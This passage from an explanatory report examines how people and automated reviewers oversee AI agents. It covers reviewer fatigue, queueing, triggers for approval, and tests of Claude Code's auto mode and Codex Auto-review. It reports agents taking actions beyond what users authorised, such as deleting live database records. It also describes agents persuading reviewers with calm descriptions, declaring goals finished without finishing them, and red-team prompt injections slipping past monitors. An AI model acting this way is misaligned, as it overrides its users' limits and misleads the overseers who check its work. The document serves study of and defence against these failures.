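Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better also seemed to help, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people using each of these two screens let through 7 out of 30 harmful requests.

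Even with the short description, the volunteers caught harmful requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks and the people differed, but it also matters that these volunteers only had to review requests, and that half the requests were harmful. The study therefore shows that better requests help people who are already paying attention, but not that they restore lost attention. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare.

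A clearer screen can also make people too sure of themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

The shop should still show its clerks the invoice, the confirmed account number and the reason for the order. But reading 400 requests a day carefully, at 33 seconds each, would take 3.7 hours, spread over the day and night. Even if the best screen kept its full catch rate of 75.8 percent when clerks were tired and errors were rare, which is optimistic, the clerks would still approve about one harmful action in four and refuse about 57 legitimate actions a day.

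## Choosing which actions wait for a person

A clerk can read a request in 33 seconds, but checking it against the invoice, the original order and the stock count takes longer, say two minutes. At that rate, reviewing the purchasing agent's 400 consequential actions a day would take 800 minutes. One clerk who did nothing else could review 240 of them in an eight-hour shift, so the shop has to choose which actions wait for a person.

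### How queues form

Engineers describe the load on a group of reviewers by its utilisation, which is the share of their time that requests take up:

utilisation = requests per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers

If utilisation is above one, requests arrive faster than people can answer them and the backlog grows without limit. Requests also queue when utilisation is below one, because they arrive irregularly, some take longer to answer than others, and people can't save idle time for busy periods.

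For a single reviewer and randomly timed requests, a standard formula gives the average wait as the review time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is utilisation. With two-minute reviews, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 0.80 | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 0.90 | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 0.95 | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 0.99 | 3.3 hours |

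A 10 percent increase in requests, from 27 an hour to 29.7, makes the wait eleven times as long. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses the version of this formula for several reviewers. It concludes that nobody can sensibly write a trigger, a rule for when an action must wait for a person, without knowing how many reviewers will be available.

The shop's agent takes about 17 consequential actions an hour, so a clerk who was always on duty would be busy 56% of the time, and requests would wait two or three minutes. But the shop has nobody on duty at night. A clerk who works one shift arrives to find 267 requests from the previous 16 hours, which is more than a day's work. After the 63-hour weekend, 1,050 requests are waiting.

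Limiting the clerk's workload does not clear this backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes rules for institutions that review AI output, shows that a cap on review time keeps each review substantive but lets the queue grow. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it. At 30 requests an hour, the weekend's backlog means a 35-hour wait.

If the business grew tenfold, the agent would take 4,000 consequential actions a day. Reviewing them all would require at least six people on duty at every hour, or 18 eight-hour shifts a day. Hiring those reviewers might take months, while the agent could take on the extra work in an afternoon.

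A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check each item less carefully. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI-assisted work, points out that every extra minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so careful checking causes more delay when the queue is long.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. It suggests tracking how long requests have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. If the load exceeds the maximum, the deployer should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents down is often the cheapest option, since most of the shop's orders can wait an hour.

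### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss that the shop could not recover. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer with catch rate *q* reduces it to (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*, but the shop pays *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The shop should therefore ask a person when the loss that review prevents is larger than its cost:

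*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and a review costs $2. If reviewers catch 50 percent of harmful actions, a review pays for itself only if the unrecoverable loss from a harmful action would exceed $4,000. At the 13.6 percent catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, the threshold is about $14,700. When reviewers miss a lot, the rule therefore implies sending them fewer actions or finding a way to raise the catch rate, though managers may want to send more to be safe.

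The loss can be smaller or larger than the price. If the bank could usually recover 60 percent of a $10,000 payment, *L* is $4,000. The false notice that a kettle is unsafe is free to publish but might cost thousands in lost sales.

The chance of harm matters just as much. A review of an ordinary $300 payment costs $2 and prevents an average loss of 15 cents. If the supplier's account number has just changed and the chance of fraud is 10 percent, the same review prevents an average loss of $15.

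The rule leaves out the cost of refusing legitimate actions by mistake. With the best approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused about 14 percent of legitimate actions. If each mistaken refusal costs the shop $5 to sort out, the average review costs about 70 cents more, and the threshold rises from $4,000 to roughly $5,400.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the value of information, which is how much a decision improves when the decider knows more. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents question their users only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeded the effort of giving one. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. However, those agents were asking people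 what they wanted, which people mostly know. Someone asked whether an invoice is genuine may not know, so the rule has to include the catch rate.

The cost of a review also changes during the day. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticise earlier models for treating the cost of asking an expert as fixed. When a team's size is fixed, each new request delays later ones, so Wang and Rachev add the cost of this delay, the "shadow price of capacity", to the cost of the review itself. They prove that the best policy is a threshold that rises as the backlog grows. For example, if delays from a long queue added $3 to the cost of the shop's $2 review, the threshold would rise from $4,000 to $10,000 until the queue shortened.

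When the automated system becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall, as long as the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. Wang and Rachev also find that if actions requiring human review arrive faster, on average, than people can review them, no policy can keep both the risk and the queue under control. The only remedies are to add reviewers or give the agent less work. Their model assumes that human review removes all the risk, so it overstates the benefit of review when reviewers miss things.

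### When more review makes an agent less safe

The rule for when to ask a person treats the catch rate as fixed, but Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate late in their sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, explores the consequences if fatigue caused the drop.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, choosing mostly hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model scored the risk of the cases that fixed rules could not settle. Every action scoring above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

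The scores did not separate safe from dangerous actions well. To keep every dangerous action from running automatically, the system had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too. Turan counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times worse than an unnecessary review request, so with a perfect reviewer the best policy was to send almost every action for review.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. This reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 percent.

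| Requests before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent, at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions to the reviewer improves safety at first, because fewer dangerous ones run unchecked. Past a certain point it reduces safety, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

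Nobody has fitted this fatigue curve to real people, and the result also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding routine ones at the end of the day would not harm the earlier reviews. An agent's actions don't usually arrive in order of risk, but an organization that collects them into batches can sort them that way.

Turan also measured how far three language models, each playing an assigned character, agreed on which actions were risky. Their kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The most pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious only 45. Some of this disagreement came from the models' instructions, and human reviewers might agree more or less.

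The shop can apply the same idea without assuming a particular fatigue curve. Suppose the 20 riskiest of the day's 400 actions account for 60 percent of the expected harm. A rested clerk who reviews only those 20, with a catch rate of 80 percent, prevents 48 percent of the total expected harm in 40 minutes. Tired clerks who review all 400, with a catch rate of 15 percent, prevent 15 percent of it and take more than 13 hours.

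An 80 percent catch rate is optimistic, but the clerk would need to catch only 25 percent to match the tired clerks. The choice of the 20 actions matters more. If the shop picked them at random, they would account for about 5 percent of the harm, and even the rested clerk would prevent only 4 percent. With the original selection, the other 380 actions still account for 40 percent of the harm, which hard limits or another kind of check would have to address.

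### What should trigger a request

Regulators increasingly want deployers to define triggers, and most proposals draw on the same few properties of an action. In the shop, four triggers might produce the day's 20 requests:

| Trigger | Rule | Requests a day | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Payment over $2,000 | 3 | An extra zero on a $300 invoice | Small payments that add up |
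| Irreversibility | Safety notices, and large orders that the supplier will not take back | 5 | The false notice about the kettle | Returnable goods that nobody returns |
| Novelty | New product, new supplier or changed bank details | 8 | A payment to a stranger's account | Familiar orders the shop no longer needs |
| Uncertainty | The agent cannot match an invoice to an order | 4 | Ambiguous paperwork | Mistakes made with confidence |

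Amount and irreversibility roughly measure the loss, while novelty and uncertainty roughly measure the chance of harm. The rule for asking multiplies the loss by the chance of harm, so an agent whose trigger uses only one of them will often ask about the wrong actions. A trigger that combines them is better, such as one that makes the agent ask about a new supplier only if the order exceeds $100.

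**Amount** is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can read it from the request. In a worked example in *SARC*, any purchase order of at least €50,000 waits up to 10 minutes for a procurement manager, and the software refuses it if nobody answers. Staffing matters here because at a utilisation of 0.9, the average wait in the earlier table is 18 minutes, so many good orders would expire before anyone saw them.

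**Irreversibility** is a poor trigger on its own because it includes actions that nobody would need to undo, such as emailing a supplier to ask for its opening hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as sending emails and making purchases. In the shop, that covers 350 of the 400 consequential actions.

Selecting actions by **novelty** can catch problems the manager did not anticipate. But it produces the most requests when the shop is changing fastest, such as when it stocks up for a holiday, and the staff may then be too busy to answer.

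**Uncertainty** works as a trigger for review only if the agent recognises that it might be wrong. Dong and colleagues call fixed confidence thresholds brittle, because each task needs its own setting. Such thresholds also don't account for the stakes. If the shop requires review whenever the agent is less than 97 percent sure, a person will check a $50 order at 95 percent but not a $9,000 order at 99 percent. If a wrong order loses its full price, the expected loss is $2.50 on the $50 order and $90 on the $9,000 order.

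An uncertain agent can sometimes find the answer without asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask. When the penalty for asking is small, the best policy is to ask at once. With a larger penalty, the agent should ask only after one failed search, and with still larger penalties, only after three or six. For example, an agent unsure of a box size could check last month's invoice before interrupting a clerk.

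*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, adds a trigger for an agent that is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed steps. In the shop, this could stop the agent from repeating the same payment long before it spent $10,000.

Some risks come from a sequence of actions, as with the weekend's kettle orders or the raw invoices in the example from Hossain and colleagues. The shop should therefore base its triggers on running totals and recent steps as well as single actions.

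*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system in which a review can be started by software that applies a fixed rule, by the agent itself, or by a program that coordinates the agents and can detect unusual patterns or rising costs. In the prototype, a simulated supply chain, the agents made about 32 tool calls per run and paused for review about nine times. A script approved every request, so the test showed that the pauses worked but not how well people would use them. If a business ran many such tasks, nine reviews per run would soon fill an employee's day.

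### Plans, batches and single actions

A person can also review more of the agent's work without answering more requests, by approving several actions at once. For the shop's 150 daily payments, the options look like this:

| What the person approves | Number of requests | Easy to notice | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purchasing plan | 1 a week | Goods the shop does not need, or a budget that is too high | A wrong account number or final price |
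| A batch for each of 20 suppliers | Up to 20 a day | Duplicate orders and unusual totals | One odd item in a long list |
| Each payment | 150 a day | The exact amount and recipient | A pattern across several payments |

Reviewing the agent's plan is a good way to decide what the agent should do. The manager may know that the shop is about to stop selling kettles, and can remove them from the plan before the agent contacts anyone. But as Zhu and Cai point out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action.

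The agent can still change a plan after a person approves it, so the shop should set the approved products, quantities and prices as limits at its gateway. The agent must ask for approval again before exceeding them.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested involving people at two stages. Participants first edited the agent's plan, then took part as the agent turned each step into an exact action with its inputs filled in. The study trained participants to split any step that contained two actions, because the agent might carry out only one. For example, if a step said "Order the boxes and cancel the old order", the agent could place the new order without cancelling the old one, leaving the shop with both.

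Asking for approval only when the work is finished reduces interruptions but can waste a lot of effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error could spread through everything that followed and force them to start again.

Reviewing actions in batches is a compromise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all of its changes at once, so that the reviewer can compare related actions. A clerk who saw the weekend's kettle orders one at a time might approve each of them, but would find the total hard to overlook in a single batch on Monday morning.

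Approving actions in batches only works if none of them has taken effect yet. The shop would have to hold its orders until the clerk arrived, which is fine for packaging but not for an item that is about to sell out. Large batches also encourage people to approve everything in one click. Sorting each batch by risk and asking for a separate decision on each of the riskiest few items would reduce that danger.

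These methods work best together. The manager could approve a plan each Monday, the clerk could check the batches each morning, and only the 20 actions that set off a trigger would need individual approval.

### What a request should show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, found that most approval requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, appear mostly for file edits and plans.

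The order of the information matters too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the system's own reason for stopping the action above the agent's description, because an agent can describe a dangerous command in a calm and reasonable way. For the packaging payment with a changed account number, a good request might look like this:

- **Why the gateway stopped this:** the account number differs from the one the manager confirmed by phone.
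- **Action:** pay $300 to an account ending in 4471. The confirmed account ends in 9920.
- **Agent's reason:** invoice for 500 boxes.
- **Related actions:** two other payments to this supplier in the past week, totalling $540, both to the confirmed account.
- **If this is a mistake:** the bank may be unable to recover the money.
- **Choices:** refuse, correct the account number, hold while phoning the supplier, or approve.
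- **If nobody answers:** the payment expires at noon on Monday.

The software also has to match each answer to the right request. If it keeps only one "current" request, a clerk who clicks "approve" just as a new request appears may approve the new one without seeing it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a harness that gives every request its own number and rejects answers to expired requests. If someone stops the agent, the harness withdraws all the agent's open requests, so a late click cannot approve an action from a stopped task. If the clerk corrects an action, *SARC* requires the software to check the new version against every rule before running it.

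*SARC* also requires that an unanswered request count as refused. Otherwise, actions would go ahead without approval whenever the shop's clerks were too busy to answer. This is the right default for most payments, but refusing can also cause harm. If a manufacturer recalls a heater that really is dangerous, the shop should not keep selling it all weekend because nobody answered. For the few actions where delay is the main danger, the shop needs someone on call or a safe temporary step that the agent can take without asking, such as hiding the product's page.

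### When nobody knows the chance of harm

The rule for asking is less exact than it looks because its most important number, the chance of harm, is usually a guess. If the chance is one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the $4,000 threshold falls to $400. If it is one in ten thousand, the threshold rises to $40,000.

Measuring such a small chance takes a lot of work. If the shop carefully audits *n* actions and finds none harmful, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would have to audit 3,000 actions without finding any harm, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. The result would be an average, which is a poor guide to rare cases such as payments to new suppliers. Turan's reviewers also disagreed about which actions were risky, and auditors can count only the harm they recognise.

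The chance of harm is hard to estimate, so a threshold shouldn't be trusted to the nearest dollar. But a shop that can review 20 actions a day mainly needs to know which actions are riskier than others. It can judge that a wrong account number is more dangerous than a late delivery without knowing how often either occurs. If it has underestimated every chance of harm by a factor of ten, the same 20 actions still rank highest.

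The ranking fails when the shop underestimates one kind of harm much more than the rest. For example, unnecessary orders caused by a faulty stock count would be near the bottom of the list. To find such gaps, the clerk could also review five actions a day chosen at random from the other 380. This would prevent very little harm directly, but after 200 working days the shop would have 1,000 carefully checked examples. Any harmful ones would show which triggers the shop lacked.

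### Judging within the agent's frame

Better estimates do not help if the reviewer sees only what the agent has chosen to present. Mitchell and colleagues criticize current agents for deciding how their own work is presented. They also cite evidence of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A clerk who reads that the shop needs 500 boxes will tend to ask whether $300 is a fair price, and may never ask whether the shop needs any boxes.

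*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs an independent basis for judgment. In the shop, the gateway could get the invoice from the supplier's email and recent sales from the till without going through the agent. The clerk could then compare the agent's account with records the agent did not write.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to make reviewers think for themselves. The clerk could write down how many boxes the shop needs before seeing the agent's figure. The screen could show several suppliers instead of one recommendation, or the clerk could be asked what evidence would change their mind. All of these take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. The shop has time for such a step on the most serious of its 20 daily requests, but it wouldn't if it had 400.

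Independent records can also be wrong. If the stock database wrongly shows zero kettles, a clerk who checks it will make the same mistake as the agent, and only someone who looks in the warehouse will find the kettles. Approval requests also can't show what the agent failed to do. If it never asks the cheapest supplier for a quote, or forgets to reorder a popular product, nobody is asked to review the omission. The manager can find such omissions only by starting from the shop's needs, for example by choosing a few products each week and working out what the agent should have ordered.

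## Handing routine review to another AI

A clerk who reviews only the 20 riskiest of the purchasing agent's 400 consequential actions a day leaves 380 unchecked, and those account for 40 percent of the expected harm. The shop could pass those 380 to an automated reviewer, a second AI system that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. It runs overnight, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated reviewer's catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. But the shop would then rely on one AI model to catch another's mistakes.

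### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code's automated reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. As Anthropic describes it, an action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can forbid an action outright or allow a narrow one, such as running a program that tidies code.
2. If no rule settles the matter, actions that cannot change anything go ahead, such as reading or searching files. So do edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo those later.
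3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including commands to the computer, web requests and the starting of helper agents. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the exact actions the agent has requested. It does not see the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions.
4. A quick first stage answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
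5. If the first stage objects, a second stage reads the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It withholds results because web pages and files may contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer also did worse in Anthropic's tests when it saw everything. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

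However, the reviewer cannot always tell where a detail came from. In the shop, it would see the manager's instruction and a request to pay $300 to an account ending in 4471, but not the invoice, so it could not check whether the agent had copied the account number correctly.

The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A user can authorise many of these actions, but the request has to cover the action itself, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not. No request can override the hard denies, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

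When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total, according to *auto mode*, Claude Almanac's guide to the feature. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The user can also look through recently blocked actions and approve one to retry it.

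If there is no user to ask, repeated blocks end the task. This could stop a faulty purchasing agent at 2 a.m., but three mistaken blocks in a row could also leave the shop without a working agent until morning.

The reviewer also checks tasks that the agent hands to a helper. A helper takes its instructions from the main agent, so a reviewer that saw only those instructions would treat everything in them as authorised. When the helper finishes, the reviewer reviews its actions and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

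Auto mode has since spread beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data Anthropic has published with the change covers only Claude Code.

### Review at the edge of the workspace

OpenAI released a comparable feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, instead of the user.

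*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

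This division suits programming because so few actions leave the sandbox. The purchasing agent's job is to deal with outsiders, so all 400 of its consequential actions would need review. Those make up 17 percent of its actions, compared with 7 percent in OpenAI's example. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation also warns that the feature judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and that it should be used alongside other safeguards rather than replace them.

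### What the developers found

Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary calls and missed 17 percent of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

The first stage alone would have missed 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. Anthropic added the second stage, accepting more misses in return for far fewer needless refusals. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

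OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach. It refused 99.3 percent of invented prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal data, but 90.2 percent when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and say it is not a safeguard against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

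In Anthropic's flagged sessions from real work, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 percent of sessions with auto mode and 6.3 percent with manual approval. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live company database, scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which could exaggerate the difference. If the safety systems flagged sessions over trivial matters more readily in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged auto-mode sessions even if it were just as common.

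Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, looked for weaknesses more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The results on unseen attacks suggest that the improvement was general, but neither rate estimates how often the reviewer misses attacks in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

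Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

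The trial's result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without the sandbox or the reviewer was 19.03 percent, so together they seem to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 720 attempts were also not independent, because they repeated 72 scenarios. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4 percent, but zero successes in 72 scenarios puts it only below about 4 percent.

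### Less favourable results

Researchers outside these companies have measured much higher miss rates, mostly with requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, for example cancelling an old computing job when similar jobs belonged to other people. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

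Auto mode let through 81 percent of the unauthorised actions. It does not send some kinds of action to the reviewer, and these made up more than a third of all the actions. The reviewer checked 160 actions. It missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose, while Anthropic collected accidents from everyday work. A shop's instructions could resemble either set of tasks. The reviewer would wrongly stop one or two of the shop's 380 actions a day at Anthropic's false-block rate, and about 121 at the rate Ji and colleagues found. At the higher rate, the agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks in roughly four hours.

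In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to investigate the cause. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code, and found that the three reviewers missed 54 to 93 percent of unauthorised actions. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything it had read.

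Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only one user's files in one part of the system. They showed the reviewers the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
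| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers were inconsistent, so the original miss rates differ from those in the first round. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions one time and 16 of the same 24 another time. Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

The agents improved too. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a shop manager may forget an important one. Codex's reviewer also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. If a rule must never fail, the shop should make it a hard limit.

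Clear limits do not help when an action looks harmless but is not. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that saves a copy of an isolated workspace before running each command in it. An AI reviewer then judges what the command did, and if it blocks the command, the software restores the saved copy.

On 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 19.7 percent with no review, 14.8 percent with auto mode and 6.7 percent with Caper. On 102 tasks in which the command itself gave no sign of the harm, the rates were 71.6, 62.7 and 7.8 percent. Caper blocked 1 percent of matching commands that were safe. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and another company's model as the agent, so the comparison does not test auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

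The shop could use this method for website changes by trying them on a private copy of the site. It cannot test a payment this way, because restoring a copy of the agent's workspace does not return the money.

### Learning what a user would allow

Users rarely write down every limit, so a reviewer might learn from their past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked roughly 200 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various services. A language model then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier choices and those of similar people.

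The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. Without any record of a person's choices, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and adding their decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8 percentage points. When the system answered only when highly confident, accuracy reached 94.4 percent, but it covered 25.9 percent of requests and left the rest to the user.

These figures are less impressive than they look. People had allowed 69 percent of the requests in the test, so a program that approved everything would have been 69 percent accurate. The system granted 15.2 percent of the requests that users would have refused. The test also excluded all cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which were probably harder to predict.

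Software that matches users' choices can also repeat their mistakes. Only 18.7 percent of the participants gave appropriate permissions for at least 90 percent of the data types they saw, and sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. The shop could let software learn which brand of box the manager prefers, but not whether a new account number is genuine.

### Who oversees the reviewer

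When one AI reviews another, people still write the rules, hear appeals and audit a sample of decisions. The companies that Vorwerck interviewed rely mainly on rules. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

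But the deployer writes only some of the rules. Anthropic's customers can change what the reviewer trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. They cannot change the instructions for deciding whether a user has consented, which is where most of the misses in Anthropic's own test occurred. A manager who turns on auto mode without changing any settings leaves most of the decisions about what counts as dangerous to Anthropic.

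Appeals can correct the reviewer's mistake when it blocks a genuine order, because someone will probably complain, but nobody appeals when it wrongly approves one. Audits therefore need to include approved actions. Codex keeps transcripts of its automated reviews by default, which gives an auditor a record to check.

The agent and the reviewer may also miss the same problems. In the versions that Yang and colleagues tested, both models came from the same company, and Qwen Code used one model for both jobs. None of these studies measured how often the agent and the reviewer make the same errors. Buying the reviewer from another company might help, but it would not give the reviewer information it lacks. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure, every model missed at least 29 percent of the unauthorised ones until it was told the limits.

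An automated reviewer given the same wrong figure as the agent will repeat the agent's mistake, even if the two use models from different developers. Giving the reviewer independent records would help more than getting a second opinion based on the same figure, but each extra document gives an attacker another place to hide instructions.

A reviewer that relies on the agent's own account has even less evidence. In Claude Code, a separate AI decides from the conversation alone whether the agent has reached its goal. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that "Finish the project" is a poor goal for this check, because the agent can satisfy it just by saying it has finished.

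Depending on one provider also creates practical risks. An outage or a suspended account could disable the agent and the reviewer at once, so the shop's gateway should hold any payment if the reviewer doesn't respond. An update could also change how both behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. A reviewer that works with today's agent may therefore do worse with the next one.

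The shop still has to compare automated review with what would otherwise happen to the 380 actions. The rested clerk's 20 reviews prevent 48 percent of the expected harm. If the automated reviewer prevented 83 percent of the harm in the other 380, in line with Anthropic's 52 real cases, the two together would prevent about 81 percent of the total. If it prevented only 30 percent of the harm in those 380, in line with the tasks designed by Ji and colleagues, they would still prevent 60 percent of the total. But if the shop then stopped using the clerk and gave all 400 actions to that weaker reviewer, it would prevent only 30 percent, less than the clerk alone.

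## Monitoring and stopping a running agent

About 19 percent of the expected harm from the purchasing agent's actions gets past both the rested clerk and the better automated reviewer. The shop then depends on someone noticing the fault and stopping the agent. A useful measure is time to stop, which runs from the start of a fault until the agent's last harmful action takes effect.

### The four parts of time to stop

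Suppose that on a Tuesday afternoon a fault makes the agent pay the same $300 invoice ten times a minute, and nothing limits its spending. The shop takes 26 minutes to stop it:

| Part | What happens | Minutes | Money that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The manager comes out of a meeting and sees the bank balance | 15 | $45,000 |
| Deciding | The manager checks whether the payments are genuine and phones the owner | 8 | $24,000 |
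| Sending the stop | The manager logs in and cancels the agent's payment key | 1 | $3,000 |
| Finishing actions under way | The bank works through payments it has already accepted | 2 | $6,000 |
| Total | | 26 | $78,000 |

The hourly spending ceiling would have ended this within about three minutes, but it would not stop a fault that sends emails.

Noticing the fault takes the longest and is the easiest part to shorten. The agent normally makes a payment about every ten minutes. An alarm set to go off at ten payments in ten minutes would sound within the first minute of the fault, and would almost never sound by chance unless the agent places its orders in bunches. With this alarm, the shop would stop the agent in 12 minutes and lose $36,000. If the alarm also made the gateway hold all further payments without waiting for a person to decide, the loss would be about $3,000.

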